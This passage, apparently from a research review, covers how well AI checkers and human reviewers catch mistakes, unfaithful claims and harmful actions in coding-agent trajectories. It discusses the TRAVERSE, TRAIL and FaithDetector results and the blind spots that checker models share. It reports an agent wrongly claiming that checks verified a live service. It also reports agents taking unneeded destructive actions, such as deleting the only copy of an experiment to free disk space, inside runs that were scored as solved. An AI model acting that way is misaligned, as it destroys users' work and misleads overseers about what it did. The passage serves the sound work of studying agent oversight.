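If one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alarms per 100 sessions, of which five would be justified, and it would miss about five more decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss only one, but it would raise 85 alarms, and following up that many would save a person little work compared with reviewing every session.

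An agent can also use the graph to check its own work before reporting. Sun and colleagues added such a review to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on publicly documented problems. In one task, checks of an online service passed because the program had returned a stored response. Codex reported that the checks had verified the service when it worked without the review, but with the review it found that the program had made no live request and told the user that the connection was still untested. The review exposed the problem in all five tasks, but this doesn't give a success rate because there was only one run per condition and the cases were chosen for their known faults.

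### Finding mistakes in the raw record

A monitor could also look for mistakes in the raw trajectory. To test this, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. They sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The resulting benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 of the runs.

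The study focused on the first mistake because errors tend to spread. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Reading only the end of a run doesn't help much, since the last step looked correct in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs.

Six models acted as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the faulty software runs, naming the exact first mistake in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on the faulty terminal runs, with 32.3%. A person may only need to know roughly where to look, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the software runs. In the rest, it would have sent the reader to the wrong place or found no mistake.

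GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63% of the faulty bioinformatics runs, which were much shorter, averaging about 12 steps. These runs also involved different work, so length alone may not explain the gap. But Rahman and colleagues report that, within each field, judges were furthest off on the longest runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven models placed the critical step within a short window in 40% to 44% of runs on average, but only 13% to 26% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

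The judges also had trouble telling whether a software run contained any mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones, so a team using it would reread many sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the sound runs but caught only 32% of the faulty ones, so a team using it would accept most of the faulty runs.

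Scores were even lower on an earlier benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which has 841 labeled errors in 148 traces. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which later used TRAIL to test another method, defines this score as the share of a model's reported errors that match a labeled error in both location and type. TRAVERSE tests only whether a model can locate the first mistake, so the two results don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

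FaithDetector's 87% is far higher than any of these scores, partly because it uses a newer model and partly because its task is easier. To check whether all the tests passed, a model has to find the test runs and compare them with the code changes, whereas to find an unspecified mistake, it has to judge every step. An agent's summary can therefore help a checker even when parts of it are false, because it gives the checker specific claims to look up.

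### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also used a language model to look for harmful actions in all the runs, including those that solved their task. It identified 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3%. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The project passed its check, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. As with the shop's deleted table, a test of the finished project can't reveal the loss, and FaithDetector would have nothing to check if the agent didn't mention clearing the directory.

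Few of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, between 3 and 14 depending on which of two models judged the actions. If each of those runs destroyed three weeks of work, a check that always prevented the loss would still save an average of about 9 to 40 minutes per run across the whole collection.

A tool designed to find mistakes in the task could easily miss these actions. More than half (54%) were in steps that human labelers marked as correct, probably because clearing space or removing an obstacle helps the agent finish. A search for dangerous-looking commands would have missed 77% of the actions. The before-and-after comparison suggested for the shop's tables would work whatever command the agent used.

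### Shared blind spots

A second checker adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 13% of false claims. If their misses are independent, about 1.7% of false claims (0.13²) will get past both, but if they always miss the same claims, the full 13% will.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are closer to the second case, because they share their design, training data and training goals. The problem is worst when the reviewer sees only the code, because a reviewer with the same habits may repeat any misunderstanding the author had about what the code was for. A written specification gives the reviewer something outside the code to compare it with.

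Using a different model as the checker helps only partly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

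A second pass by the same model can still find something new. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so almost half came from only one review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each review their own drafts, with opposite outcomes. The paper's explanation is that Claude may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find, while Codex had left more errors to catch.

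In the FaithDetector test, an OpenAI model checked reports written mostly by Claude models, so its 87% recall may overstate how well a model would check its own reports.

The same model can also perform very differently as a checker when it has less information. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code by AI agents, half of it wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, and one of them was GPT-6 Astra, the model FaithDetector uses. FaithDetector can look up what happened in the trajectory, but a code reviewer often has to infer what the user wanted.

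*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites two other results that fit this pattern. In one, automated checkers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. In the other, agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably found technical and data problems but missed problems of interpretation.

AI reviewers can miss problems that matter to authors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared comments from three AI reviewers with comments from people on changes to instruction files for agents. Authors acted on 71% of the human concerns that all three tools had missed, compared with 55% of those that the tools had caught. Both percentages are inflated because the researchers used authors' responses to help decide which concerns were valid, but this doesn't obviously explain the gap.

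Human reviewers also miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. But human reviewers may know things about a project that nobody wrote down, and a model can't learn those by rereading the trajectory.

### Computing time and human time

A checker has to read or search the trajectory, so it costs more to run on longer trajectories, even if the reviewer spends no more time on them. The raw software traces in TRAIL averaged about 617,000 tokens, and some models couldn't process a whole trace. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading a trace of that length once would cost about $3.

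People are slower and more expensive. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and Deshpande and colleagues paid them $12.66 for each one. Traces averaged only about 13 logged operations, so the annotators spent about two to three minutes on each operation, compared with the twelve seconds per step in the cost model. They also had to classify and describe every error, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't do. Still, reading a full record carefully may take much longer than the cost model assumes, and a good automatic check would then save more.

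Small models could check runs with less computing. Rahman and colleagues trained one, Scout, to label the steps of a run as correct or incorrect, and used it to choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks, so a person reviewing the chosen attempts would see fewer failures. However, the agents had made about five attempts at each terminal task and three at each software task, and most of the extra computing went into those attempts rather than the checking.

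None of these tests measured whether people reviewed faster or caught more errors with the tools. According to its developers, FaithDetector's effect on supervision still needs testing in ongoing work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Flags may therefore draw reviewers' attention to whatever is easiest to detect.

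Reviewers may also assume that unflagged claims are more likely to be true. In the FaithDetector test, about 3% of unflagged claims were unfaithful, compared with 21% of all claims, so some extra trust would be reasonable. But the green check marks on hand-made requirement lists may have made people more confident in wrong answers, and a report without flags could do the same.
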